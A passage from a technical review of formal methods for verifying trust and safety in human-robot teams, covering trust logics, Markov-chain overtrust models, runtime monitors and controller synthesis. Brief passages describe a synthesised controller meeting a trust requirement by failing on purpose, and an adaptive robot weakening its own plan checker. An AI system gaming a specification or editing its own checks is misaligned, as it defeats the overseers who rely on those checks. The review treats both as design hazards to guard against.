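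The bounded version covers only a fixed number of future steps. It retains guards, several agents and beliefs about other agents' trust, up to a fixed depth of nesting. Because it omits "always" and "eventually", it can establish that a user will not overtrust the robot within a certain number of steps, but not that she will never do so.

That number has to be small because the algorithm stores what every agent has observed at every step. With 10 possible joint observations at each step, there can be up to 10²⁰ observation histories after 20 steps. A five-minute dressing session with one observation a second has 300 steps, so engineers would have to describe it in much coarser steps, such as "left sleeve on".

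The single-agent version restores "always" and "eventually", but covers only one agent's beliefs and trust. It allows a fixed number of belief and trust operators, which cannot be nested or placed inside a probability operator. It also excludes guards, so a model cannot represent a user who accepts help only when her trust is high enough.

Its most damaging restriction is that, along any run, the truth of a trust formula may depend on which states the agent considers possible, but not on how likely she considers them. In the repeated investment game, Bob would always think that Alice might be active or passive, but the probability he assigns to her being active could move back and forth across 0.7. The restriction rules this out, and would also rule out the user described earlier, whose confidence grows over months of uneventful use.

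The almost-sure version allows only formulas of a form such as

G(ψ → P≥q[F B≥1(user, ψ)])

or the same form with competence or disposition trust in place of belief. Here ψ must stay true once it becomes true. If ψ means that the jacket is fully on, the formula requires that, whenever this happens, the user has a probability of at least q of eventually becoming certain of it. This could be a sensible requirement for a user who cannot feel her shoulder well. But the version allows only complete certainty, so it cannot express a trust level of 0.8, let alone check whether that level is too high.

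Only the bounded version is realistic for calibrated trust. Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about software, and consider the other two versions less practical because of their restrictions.

### Where the numbers come from

The results depend heavily on the priors. In the investment game, Alice's disposition trust of 1/2 is simply her prior probability that Bob is an investor. The calculation adds more in longer interactions, where evidence accumulates, but someone still has to supply the priors. Huang and colleagues suggest basing them on past experience, personal preferences and social norms, or using equal probabilities if nothing is known. They also mention physiological sensors of trust. They do not fit any priors to data from people, and the learned trust models discussed earlier show how uncertain such estimates can be.

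Castelfranchi and Falcone raised a more basic objection in a 2000 paper, long before PRTL* existed. They argued that no single probability can replace trust, because people's decisions depend on the beliefs behind their trust. In one of their examples, an anxious father wants to know whether a young man can safely accompany his daughter. He asks his son about the young man's character, education and morals rather than the probability of an assault.

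PRTL* partly answers Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection by keeping competence, willingness and dependence apart, and by deriving the degree of trust from beliefs about goals. They accept that beliefs determine a degree of trust, but object to numbers that nobody can explain. PRTL* still leaves the prior over goals unexplained, such as Alice's belief that there is a 50% chance that Bob is an investor.

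### Assumptions about what people know

The logic assumes perfect recall, meaning that agents remember everything they have observed and how many steps have passed. A user of a dressing robot will not remember every snag from last winter, and recent snags probably matter more to her. Huang and colleagues propose adding memory decay in future work. Discarding sufficiently old memories would also make checking decidable, so the more realistic model might be easier to verify.

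Agents must also be able to tell when another agent reconsiders its goals or intention, even though they cannot see what it decides. This is reasonable in the investment game, where everyone knows when Bob decides. But a self-adaptive robot might change its plan without any visible sign, or have different priorities after an overnight update. A modeller could handle this by including a possible change at every step or every night, though this would make the model larger.

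Disposition trust has a different problem because it uses the trusted agent's real intentions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative that uses the truster's own expectations. In the investment game, the alternative gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, the same as Alice's belief. They keep the simpler definition because, with nested operators, the alternative would need priors about other agents' priors.

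The existing definition also gives an unlikely intention the same weight as a likely one. If an investor shared 99% of the time and kept the money otherwise, the minimum, and therefore Alice's disposition trust, would be 0. So Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents only one or very few possible intentions in each situation.

Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest detecting overtrust by comparing Alice's disposition trust with a rating based on Bob's record. Suppose his record supports a rating of 0.6, and Alice wrongly thinks investors always share and opportunists share half the time. Her belief that Bob will share is 0.75, which is too high, but her disposition trust is still 0.5, so the test does not detect her overtrust. Belief would be the better operator to compare with the rating.

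Even belief cannot represent some ordinary mistakes, because all agents in PRTL* use the same physical probabilities and can disagree only about each other's mental states. The user in the dressing example can be wrong about which speed the robot will choose, but not about how often fast movement hurts. Huang and colleagues also prove that if an agent can observe everything, her belief that a task will succeed always matches the true probability. But a real user can know exactly what a robot is about to do and still overestimate how well it will do it. To represent this, a modeller would have to encode the robot's reliability as one of its goals, with "worn gripper" and "sound gripper" in place of "opportunist" and "investor". The mathematics would work, but the model would no longer cleanly separate competence from willingness.

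### Logics of trust without probabilities

Checking is much easier in a logic that treats trust as all or nothing. *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, defines a logic called BT, in which T(i, j, φ) means that agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ. The model specifies which states agent i regards as trustworthy with respect to j, and the formula is true if φ holds in all of those states except the current one.

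BT can also describe trust in groups. One operator means that everyone in a group trusts an agent, and another pools the trust of the group's members. A third passes trust along a chain. If a patient trusts her therapist to trust the robot to do something, then by definition she has "propagated trust" in the robot to do it, though a real patient might well disagree.

Drawel and colleagues translate BT into an ordinary temporal logic and check it with NuSMV, an existing model checker. They tested their tool on an ordering protocol for buyers and sellers. With 66 agents and about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ reachable states, the check took about half an hour on a desktop processor.

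Formalizing trust can cause problems even in these simpler logics. In a predecessor of BT, an agent could trust another to bring about φ only while φ was still false. Drawel and colleagues show that this condition leads to a paradox. If a user trusts a robot to put on her jacket, she must also trust it to bring about a state in which she no longer trusts it to do so. BT removes the condition, but a user then trusts every agent to bring about anything that is always true, such as "it is either raining or not raining". Drawel and colleagues consider this a less important problem in practice, which seems fair.

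BT cannot express how much someone trusts a robot, and it does not use Bayesian belief. It would suit a requirement that every nurse on a ward trusts a robot to deliver medicines, if someone could specify which states count as trustworthy. It would not help establish whether the nurses trusted the robot too much.

Trust can also be graded without using probabilities. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, rank statements by how possible they are and define comparative trust. Their logic also distinguishes distrust and mistrust from a lack of trust. For example, a new user of a dressing robot may have no opinion of it yet, which is different from believing that it will fail.

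### Has anyone used PRTL* on a robot?

Huang and colleagues left a model checker for future work and planned to start with the bounded version. Seven years later, no working checker for PRTL* seems to be publicly available, and nobody appears to have used the logic to verify a real robot.

Later research on cars shows some interest in the idea. In *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, Feng called PRTL* an "exciting recent result". In *CRII*, Feng outlined a project on trust in automated vehicles that aimed, among other things, to specify and verify cognitive trust formally. But the results Feng (2021) listed under the same title were trust-aware route planning and methods for explaining a system's decisions, not a checker for the logic.

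A checker for the bounded version looks feasible, since Huang and colleagues give the algorithm. It would be harder to find believable priors for a particular group of users and test whether those users' trust changes as the model predicts. Without those priors and tests, a tool could calculate a user's disposition trust to three decimal places without the result describing any real user.

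## What can be proved about the human-robot team before deployment?

Before anyone uses a robot, engineers can combine models of the robot, its adaptation rule and the person into one mathematical model and calculate how often the team would break a requirement. The result can be exact, but it describes real people only as well as the model of the person does.

### Combining the person, the robot and the adaptation rule

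Engineers describe each part by its possible states and the chances of moving between them. For example, the person might have low or high trust, the robot might be in a slow or a normal setting, and the adaptation rule might switch the robot to slow whenever it detects high trust. Each state of the full model is a combination of these, such as high trust with the slow setting. If the chance of each next state depends only on the current state, the model is a Markov chain.

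An invented example is a chain with three states: low user trust, high user trust, and an uncaught fault, where the model stops. When trust is low, a task ends in an uncaught fault with probability 0.001. If it doesn't, trust becomes high with probability 0.2 and then stays high. When trust is high, the user watches less closely, and the probability of an uncaught fault rises to 0.006.

| Trust during the task | Uncaught fault | Low trust next | High trust next |
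|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001 | 0.7992 | 0.1998 |
| High | 0.006 | 0 | 0.994 |

PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic models, can calculate the chance of at least one uncaught fault in 100 tasks. The query is P=?[F≤100 fault], where "=?" requests the probability itself instead of a yes or no. Let low(n) and high(n) be the chances of an uncaught fault in the next n tasks, starting from low and high trust. Both are 0 when n is 0, and the table gives the rest:

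low(n) = 0.001 + 0.7992 × low(n − 1) + 0.1998 × high(n − 1)

high(n) = 0.006 + 0.994 × high(n − 1)

For one task, the chances are 0.001 and 0.006. For two tasks starting from low trust, the chance is 0.001 + 0.0008 + 0.0012 = 0.003. Repeating this calculation up to 100 tasks gives a low(100) of about 0.44.

An engineer who wrongly assumed that trust stays low would calculate the probability of at least one uncaught fault in 100 tasks as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.095. A short trial would be unlikely to expose the mistake, because over the first five tasks the model with changing trust predicts uncaught faults for only 1.3% of users, and the model with fixed trust for 0.5%. If the query had no limit of 100 tasks, the probability would be 1, since a robot that keeps working will eventually have an uncaught fault.

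The chain does not yet include an adaptation rule. Suppose that the robot estimates the user's trust during each task and, if it detects high trust, reminds her afterwards that it can miss a snag. Suppose also that every reminder returns her trust to low. The result then depends on how often the robot detects high trust when it is there:

| High-trust tasks in which the robot detects it | Chance of an uncaught fault in 100 tasks |
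|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| All | 0.17 |

Even perfect detection does not reduce the chance to 0.095, because the user's trust rises again between reminders. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the twentieth reminder works as well as the first.

### When engineers know only a range

If engineers know only a range for the probability that trust turns high, rather than the exact value of 0.2, they can repeat the no-reminder calculation over that range. High trust is always worse in this chain, so the ends of the range give the lowest and highest answers. In a larger model, the worst values may not be obvious, and the tool has to search for them.

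| Uncertain figure | Range | Chance of an uncaught fault in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that trust turns high | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Chance that trust turns high | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Chance of an uncaught fault with high trust | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

A range of values can be enough to show whether the robot meets its specification. If the specification allows a chance of at most 0.4, the robot fails it for every value between 0.1 and 0.3, so a more precise estimate within that range would not change the result. If the value could be as low as 0.01, the result is inconclusive.

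How fast trust grows matters little here, because most users reach high trust within the first few tasks. The number of faults a trusting user misses matters much more, so engineers should probably focus on measuring that. They could drop the model of trust growth and assume high trust from the first task. This would raise the result only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45, and give a safe upper limit.

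### Deciding when to involve a person

Every transition in a Markov chain is random, but a robot also makes choices. In a Markov decision process, the robot picks an action in each state, and only the outcome is random. A model checker can then calculate the highest or lowest probability of an event over all possible ways of choosing actions. A stochastic game divides the choices among players who may have opposing aims.

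*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, uses a stochastic game to decide when a self-adaptive system should involve a person. The system in the paper is not a robot but software that collects data from sensors at wind and solar plants. When new devices join the network, the software can start another computer automatically, which adds 80 data requests per second. It can also assign the job to an operator, which takes longer but adds 150 requests per second because the operator can distribute the devices better.

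The model describes the operator by three things:

- Opportunity is whether the operator is on site and free. If not, the system cannot ask.
- Willingness falls with stress. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is (10 − stress)/10.
- Capability depends on training, from 0 to 1. Above 0.8 it counts as 1, below 0.4 it counts as a third of the training level, and in between it equals the training level.

The chance that the operator succeeds is willingness times capability. An operator with a stress level of 3 and a training level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

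Cámara and colleagues used the PRISM-games tool to calculate the greatest total benefit that the system can guarantee whatever its environment does. The benefit is weighted 80% towards performance and 20% towards low running costs. They repeated the calculation for many combinations of stress and training, and the operator was the better choice in about 45% of them. The operator was never the better choice with a training level below 0.4, however low the stress.

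The average benefit was 112.75 if the system always acted automatically, 114.66 if it always asked the operator first, and 118.17 if it chose the better option each time. Choosing the better option therefore improved the average by 4.8% over always acting automatically and 3.1% over always asking. The paper's own figures of nearly 8% are higher because they are measured against the worse option in each situation.

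The environment in this model only keeps time, so the game has no real opponent. The operator's formulas are also illustrative and were not tested on people. For instance, an operator's capability jumps from 0.13 to 0.40 as the training level rises from 0.39 to 0.40. The method is still promising for robots. A dressing robot could use it to decide whether to call a carer to free a snagged sleeve. The carer's trust would be part of willingness, since a carer who trusts the robot too much may leave it to sort out the snag. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) later extended the approach to deciding when a system should explain itself, and *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) extended it to preparing people for tasks.

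### Estimating the answer by simulation

Fatigue, battery charge and walking speed change continuously, which makes an exact calculation difficult. Statistical model checking instead simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds, which gives an estimated probability with a confidence interval.

Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, used this method for robots that guide patients and carry equipment in a hospital. They model each person and robot as a stochastic hybrid automaton, which has distinct states, such as standing and walking, and quantities that change continuously within each state. While a person walks for a time t, their fatigue rises from a starting value F₀ to

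F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−λt)

At F = 1, the person is exhausted and the mission fails. The rate λ varies at random around an average that depends on the person's age and health. When the robot tells the person to start or stop walking, the person obeys with a fixed probability. They may also start or stop at any time for no reason.

The property is that the robot completes its mission within a time limit. The tool, Uppaal, simulates missions until its estimate of the probability of success has a margin of error of at most 0.05. This took 29 runs when every run succeeded, because a system with a success rate below 90% would produce 29 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. It took up to 395 runs when the true probability was closer to a half.

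Lestingi and colleagues compared these estimates with 337 runs of a real robot in a university building, which took about 64 hours. In one mission the robot led a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard:

| Time limit | Estimated chance of success | Observed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 75 s | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
| 50 s | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| 40 s | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
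| 34 s | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |

The estimates match the experimental results well, but the people in the experiment were virtual. The scripts that moved them came from the same human model that produced the estimates, although a team member could also make them stop or start. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the robot model but provides almost no evidence for the human model. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan experiments with real people.

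The estimates can still improve a plan before anyone tries it. In a mission with two patients and two doctors, the model predicted that an elderly, sick patient would reach an average peak fatigue of 0.60. Taking this patient to the waiting room first allowed more rest before the second walk, and the predicted peak fell to 0.38. The relative benefit of more rest is probably more reliable than either number.

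A margin of 0.05 is far too wide for rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 simulated runs without one. That many runs is usually feasible, but for much rarer events an exact calculation or a specialised sampling method is more practical.

### Searching for dangerous mistakes

A different approach ignores how likely human errors are and searches for any combination that leads to danger. SAFER-HRC, a method for factory workspaces that people share with robots, does this. *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) added operators' errors to the method. SAFER-HRC's main safety property is that whenever the risk of an injury becomes high, a protective measure, such as limiting the robot's speed or force, reduces that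 risk within a set time.

The model includes three kinds of operator error. The operator can get the timing wrong, for example by repeating, skipping, delaying or cutting short an action. The operator can stand in the wrong place, or do the right action badly, such as leaving a screw loose. A program called Zot searches for a sequence of events in which these errors break the safety property.

In one sequence, the operator stops a mobile robot to inspect a part but signals it to resume before doing the inspection. Five time steps later, the robot's arm could strike the operator's head or arms. With the protective measures in the model, the robot's speed and force stay low enough to keep the risk acceptable.

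*Formally-based Model-Driven Development of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Lestingi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the formal method found 60 hazards, while a team of safety experts analysing the same factory layout manually found 31. This is one comparison with one team, and the counts don't show how serious the hazards were. Still, a program could plausibly be better than people at working through hundreds of combinations of body parts, robot parts and locations.

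The program also found false hazards, in which the robot or operator was somewhere they could not physically be. Engineers removed these by adding constraints to the model. Each constraint is another assumption, and a wrong one could hide a real hazard.

The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to estimate how often people make mistakes. If a protective measure works against every sequence of errors in the search, it does not matter whether overtrust makes some of those errors more common. But in their experiments, Askarpour and colleagues allowed at most four errors in a task of about 20 actions and looked only 40 or 60 time steps ahead. The search would miss a hazard that needs a fifth error or arises after the last step.

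Trust appears in the model as "trust in design", which is part of an operator's expertise. A lack of expertise causes errors, so distrust is a source of danger in the model, but overtrust is not represented. The search can still include what an overtrusting operator might do, such as standing too close to the robot, but under a different cause, such as inattention.

### Building a controller from the specification

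In all these examples, someone designs the robot's behaviour and a tool then checks it. Formal synthesis works the other way round: a program generates the behaviour from the specification. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of a robot that must keep returning to a kitchen, go straight from there to a meeting room, recharge regularly, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. In temporal logic, part of this is

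G F(kitchen) ∧ G(kitchen → X room) ∧ G(wifi)

G F means that the robot visits the kitchen again and again, and X means "next".

A typical synthesis program divides the building into regions and labels them, for example as "kitchen" or "within wifi range". It turns the formula into an automaton that tracks which requirements the robot has met so far. It then combines the automaton with the labelled map and searches for a route that satisfies the whole formula. Tumova and colleagues illustrate two routes, the shorter of which fails because it briefly leaves wifi range.

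If a person shares the building, the program has to solve a game instead of finding a single route. It needs a strategy that responds to everything the person might do under the stated assumptions. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealisable, as the dressing robot's requirements are in a noisy room.

A synthesised controller meets its specification by construction, at least in the model, so any gap in the specification carries over to the robot. Suppose the only requirement on trust is that the user never trusts the robot more than it deserves. A synthesis program could satisfy this by making the robot fail on purpose early, much as the best plan for Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot once did. Synthesis also normally assumes that the controller can observe the current state, which is false if that state includes trust.

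*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) uses trust in planning without making the main guarantee depend on it. One person supervises several robots that must visit a set of destinations and avoid obstacles. The system estimates the person's trust in each robot from the robot's performance, the person's own performance, faults, interventions and feedback. It gives more destinations to the robots that the person trusts more, and each robot then uses a model checker to plan its route.

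Trust also determines when a robot suggests a shortcut between obstacles. The map is coarse, so a region marked as an obstacle may be mostly empty. If the person trusts the robot enough and is not busy, they use its camera to guide it through. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person takes control because they have lost trust in the robot.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the robots reach all the destinations, and the proof doesn't need a detailed model of the person. If the trust estimate is wrong, the robots may divide the work badly, for instance by giving an overtrusted robot too many destinations, but they should still finish it. The short cuts are less secure because the robot's safety there depends on the person's judgement rather than on a plan that a program has checked.

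### When the model becomes too large

The number of states grows with every detail that engineers add, a problem known as state explosion. A model of dressing with 7 levels of trust, 10 levels of fatigue, 20 stages and 4 speeds would have 5,600 combinations. Adding 35 levels of force and a count of up to 100 sessions would raise that to 19.6 million, and adding a carer with their own trust and fatigue would raise it to almost 1.4 billion.

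*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a mission in a Portuguese vineyard. Workers harvest grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. The plan must succeed with a probability of at least 0.95 while keeping down the workers' fatigue and the robots' energy use. With only three tasks, two workers and two robots, the full model had 270 million states, and the model checker PRISM timed out.

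Their solution is to split the problem. An ordinary planner first assigns and orders the tasks, ignoring the chance of failure. A second program then models only that plan, adds the probabilities of failure, and searches for the best number of times to retry each task. PRISM checks each version. For the same three tasks, splitting the problem shrank the model from 270 million states to 398.

However, the first step may discard the best plan. On problems small enough to solve completely, Vázquez and colleagues found that the full model gave better plans than their method did. Their method's plans still meet the required probability in the model, which may be enough for a safety requirement. For ten tasks, the smaller model had 1.8 million states, so splitting the problem delays state explosion but doesn't eliminate it.

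### Events that are not independent

Simple models often treat events as independent when they are not. In the vineyard model, a robot identifies a vine with probability 0.97 on each attempt, no matter how many attempts have already failed. With one retry per vine, the probability of identifying a vine is 1 − 0.03², or 0.9991, and the probability of identifying all of three vines is 0.997.

A retry helps only if the cause of the failure has gone. If half the failures come from leaves too damaged to identify, the robot succeeds on all three vines with probability 0.955, only just above the required 0.95, and a fourth vine would bring it below. Similarly, workers' fatigue counts against a plan in the model, but it does not raise the modelled probability that their next task fails unless someone updates the figures.

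This matters even more for trust. In the hospital model, a person who ignores one instruction is no more likely to ignore the next. If everyone obeys each instruction with probability 0.9, the chance that a given person ignores five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If nine people in ten always obey and the tenth distrusts the robot and never does, the chance is 1 in 10. The average obedience rate is 90% in both cases, so a study that reported only the average would not show which case holds.

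The operator model of Cámara and colleagues multiplies willingness by capability, which requires a similar assumption. The model then implies that stress makes operators less likely to do the job but no worse at it. Engineers can fix such problems by adding a hidden cause to the model, such as a damaged leaf or a distrustful user, but each addition multiplies the number of states and requires another probability.

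### How much data would the human model need?

The most important figure in the trust chain is the 0.006 chance of an uncaught fault with high trust. To estimate it to within 0.002 with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 5,700 tasks by users with high trust. One user getting dressed every morning would take more than 15 years to complete that many, and 57 users would take 100 days. Tasks by the same user are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

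About 34 of those tasks would end in an uncaught fault, which would hardly be acceptable if the faults could hurt someone. Engineers would probably have to introduce harmless faults instead, such as bringing the wrong jacket, and count how many the users miss. They would then have to assume that users miss a sleeve that is starting to pull about as often as they miss a wrong jacket.

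## How can a guarantee survive after the robot or the person changes?

Calculations made before deployment apply to the robot and the person as they were modeled. If the robot learns or the user grows more trusting, engineers can repeat the calculations, monitor the running system for violations, or enforce limits that hold regardless of what the robot has learned or what the user believes.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

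In the MAPE-K loop, a robot can plan a change and carry it out without a check in between. MAPLE-K, an extension from the European research project RoboSAPIENS, adds a step called "legitimate" between planning and execution. Baxter, van Acker and colleagues define this step precisely in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*. If a checker accepts the plan, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the planner tries again or the robot uses a default safe plan.

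The checker must not use a neural network, even if the planner does, because neural networks cannot always be guaranteed to meet safety requirements. Another adaptation loop may modify the planner but never the checker, because otherwise a robot could get its plans accepted by weakening the check.

Baxter and colleagues tried the design on a small wheeled robot with part of its laser scanner blocked. The robot detected the blockage and turned as it drove to see the hidden area. This worked in simulation, but on the real robot, scanner noise looked like brief blockages and made the robot spin unnecessarily. The team does not report how many unsafe plans the checker rejected, so the trials are better evidence for the adaptation than for the checker.

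A checker that relies on tests can miss any danger the tests miss. *UAMTERS* (2026) points out that research on testing self-adaptive robots has mostly produced new test cases and seldom measured their quality. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, RoboSAPIENS aims to demonstrate its tools only up to technology readiness level 4, validation in a laboratory.

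A model checker can provide a stronger check than tests. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write controllers as ordered lists of rules. Before each run, the model checker PRISM calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement in the new environment. If the current list fails, the system tries its stored lists and then asks the language model for a new one. If the new list also fails, the system postpones the run by default. In one example, a list had a worst-case probability of 0.793 of reaching two goals in the right order, below the required 0.8, and its replacement had a probability of 0.822.

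On simple grid maps that the language model had not seen, the rule lists passed about 90% of the time, compared with at most 77% for other reusable controllers. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than generating a controller for each new environment.

The PRISM model checker provides the guarantee, so nobody has to trust the language model. However, the system needs an accurate model of the environment before it starts. A robot can get a map of a building, but it has no comparable model of how its user will react to a snag on a given day.

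*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) addresses conditions that designers did not foresee. Its program updates its model during operation, rechecks it, and blocks the most dangerous situations until the model meets the requirements. On a simulated ship, the program blocked a situation by making an emergency stop. It restored compliance with the requirements in 14 of 20 cases in which a fixed controller had failed.

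However, the requirements were very weak. One allowed any chance below 95% of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations. The study therefore provides evidence that the method can find a controller that meets these requirements, but not that the ship would be safe.

### Recalculating while the robot dresses someone

A dressing robot may not have time to run a model checker during the task, so Rafiq and colleagues did most of the calculation in advance. Their model is a Markov chain with ten states, such as a possible snag, a request for the user's help and an abandoned session. It uses symbols instead of numbers for most of the probabilities. The tools PRISM and PARAM turn questions about the model into algebraic formulas, and the robot puts its latest estimates into these formulas as it works.

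One part of the model is small enough to solve by hand. When the robot starts to deal with a snag, it asks the user for help with probability a, tries to free the sleeve itself with probability b, and otherwise abandons the session. If the user fails to free the sleeve, which happens with probability f, the robot chooses again. If the robot's own attempts succeed with probability s, the chance that it resolves the snag is

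r = (a(1 − f) + b·s) / (1 − a·f)

The settings listed with the model include a = 0.65 and b = 0.05. Suppose also that s is 0.8 and that 20% of sessions have one such snag. If the robot abandons sessions only because of these snags, the results are:

| User fails to free the sleeve | Robot resolves the snag | Robot abandons the session |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of attempts | 68% | 6.4% |
| 50% of attempts | 54% | 9.2% |
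| 80% of attempts | 35% | 12.9% |

The robot must abandon fewer than 10% of sessions, so it passes in the first two cases and fails in the third. Its software is the same in all three, but the user has become less able to help.

The robot can be slow to detect such a change. Its update rule gives each observation a weight of α^(−age), so with α = 1.1 an observation ten time units old counts 39% as much as a new one. But the designers' initial estimate keeps its full weight. If they estimated f at 5% with a weight of c₀ = 10, a user who suddenly could not free the sleeve at all would have to fail 13 times in a row before the robot calculated that it no longer met the requirement. A smaller c₀ would make the robot react sooner, but would also make it more likely to react to a run of bad luck.

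When a calculated risk crosses its threshold, the robot can slow down, pull with less force, stop or abandon the session. These responses may protect the user, but abandoning a session does not help the robot meet a limit on abandoned sessions. Recalculating the risk can show that the robot is no longer guaranteed to meet that limit, but it may not provide a way to restore the guarantee.

The requirements and formulas need checking too. In the paper's printed code, the robot returns to its starting position after abandoning a session and starts again. The requirement P≥0.9[F(dressing complete)] is only that the dressing eventually succeeds, so any robot with some chance of success on each attempt will meet it, however many attempts it abandons first. A better version would be P≥0.9[¬abandoned U complete], where U means "until".

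The paper also gives a formula for the chance that a snag gets worse undetected:

P = (100·p₂·p₃ + 98·p₂ − 99) / (88·p₂ − 100)

Here p₂ is the chance of detecting a possible snag, and p₃ is the chance of continuing to monitor it without acting. According to the text, P rises with p₃, but in the printed formula it falls. With p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.2, the formula gives a probability of −0.35. A simple check would catch this negative value, but not an incorrect formula that gave plausible answers.

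The thresholds are also inconsistent. In one chart, the safety threshold for this event is a probability of 50%. In another, the alert threshold is an expected cost of 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3% because the event has a cost of 10 in the model. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated their formulas over ranges of values, not in dressing sessions, and they acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the arm's continuous motion.

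### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

A runtime monitor can be much simpler, because it only has to react to sensor readings. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents such a monitor written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with four thresholds: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force.

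The distance determines an initial risk level of safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed raises the level to at least warning, and excessive force raises it to at least danger. An emergency signal always produces the highest level. Each level permits certain actions:

| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
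| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

The monitor chooses the least restrictive permitted action. Rashid proves three main theorems: the monitor always chooses a permitted action, it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is safe, and it never intervenes more severely than the table requires. The monitor responded as expected in seven example scenarios, including one where it ordered a protective stop when the person was at a safe distance but the contact force was too high.

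These theorems are fairly modest, since a person could check the table by eye. The main benefit is that the proofs apply to the code that runs, so no one has to show that a separate program matches the verified one.

The theorems hold for any thresholds, even an absurd stopping distance of one millimetre. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever applies the monitor. The proofs also assume that the measurements are correct. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensors.

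It also has no model of trust or intention. If an engineer added an estimate of the user's trust as another input, the proofs would cover only the estimate, not the user's actual trust. The earlier formula about withdrawing an arm has the same limitation.

Monitors can still expose problems that earlier analysis missed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The arm's monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and tests on physical hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

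### Predicting a violation

An ordinary monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. A predictive monitor also uses a model of what the robot may do next, so it can sometimes report that success or failure has become inevitable.

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, built one for a rover that inspects radiation levels in a simulated nuclear store. After each event, the monitor gives one of four verdicts:

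- True means that every continuation the model allows will satisfy the requirement.
- False means that none of them will.
- Inconclusive means that both outcomes are still possible.
- Reject means that the rover has done something the model does not allow, so the predictions no longer apply.

If the rover finds high radiation, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. Two events before the rover aborted, the monitor reported that the mission could no longer be completed. On a successful mission, the monitor reported eight events before the end that the rover would meet its coverage requirement.

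Monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, but in artificial models with 200 densely connected states it took about 0.7 seconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. The monitor can also predict only outcomes that follow from the model, so it cannot predict a motor failure that the model leaves out.

A dressing robot could use the same method. If the user asks it to stop, and every sequence of actions it is still permitted to take ends with its arm back at the starting position, the monitor can immediately report that the jacket will not be fully on. The robot can then call a carer before it finishes moving away.

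Prediction is harder when the outcome depends on the user. If the model allows her to do anything at any time, most verdicts will be inconclusive. If it assumes that she cooperates, the monitor can reach verdicts earlier, but they may be wrong when she doesn't. The reject verdict is particularly useful here because it shows when an assumption has failed. For example, if the model assumes that the user answers every question within 30 seconds and she takes longer, the monitor can return a reject verdict, and engineers will know that the guarantee no longer applies.

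### Keeping a safe distance

A safety envelope avoids many of these problems because it does not require the robot to know what the person wants. The most common example is the protective separation distance, which is how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before they reach it. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 international standard for industrial robots includes the calculation in a binding annex. In simplified form, it is

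S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is its stopping time and B is its braking distance. C combines the allowances for sensor errors, uncertainty in the robot's position, and how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The allowances total 0.2 metres.

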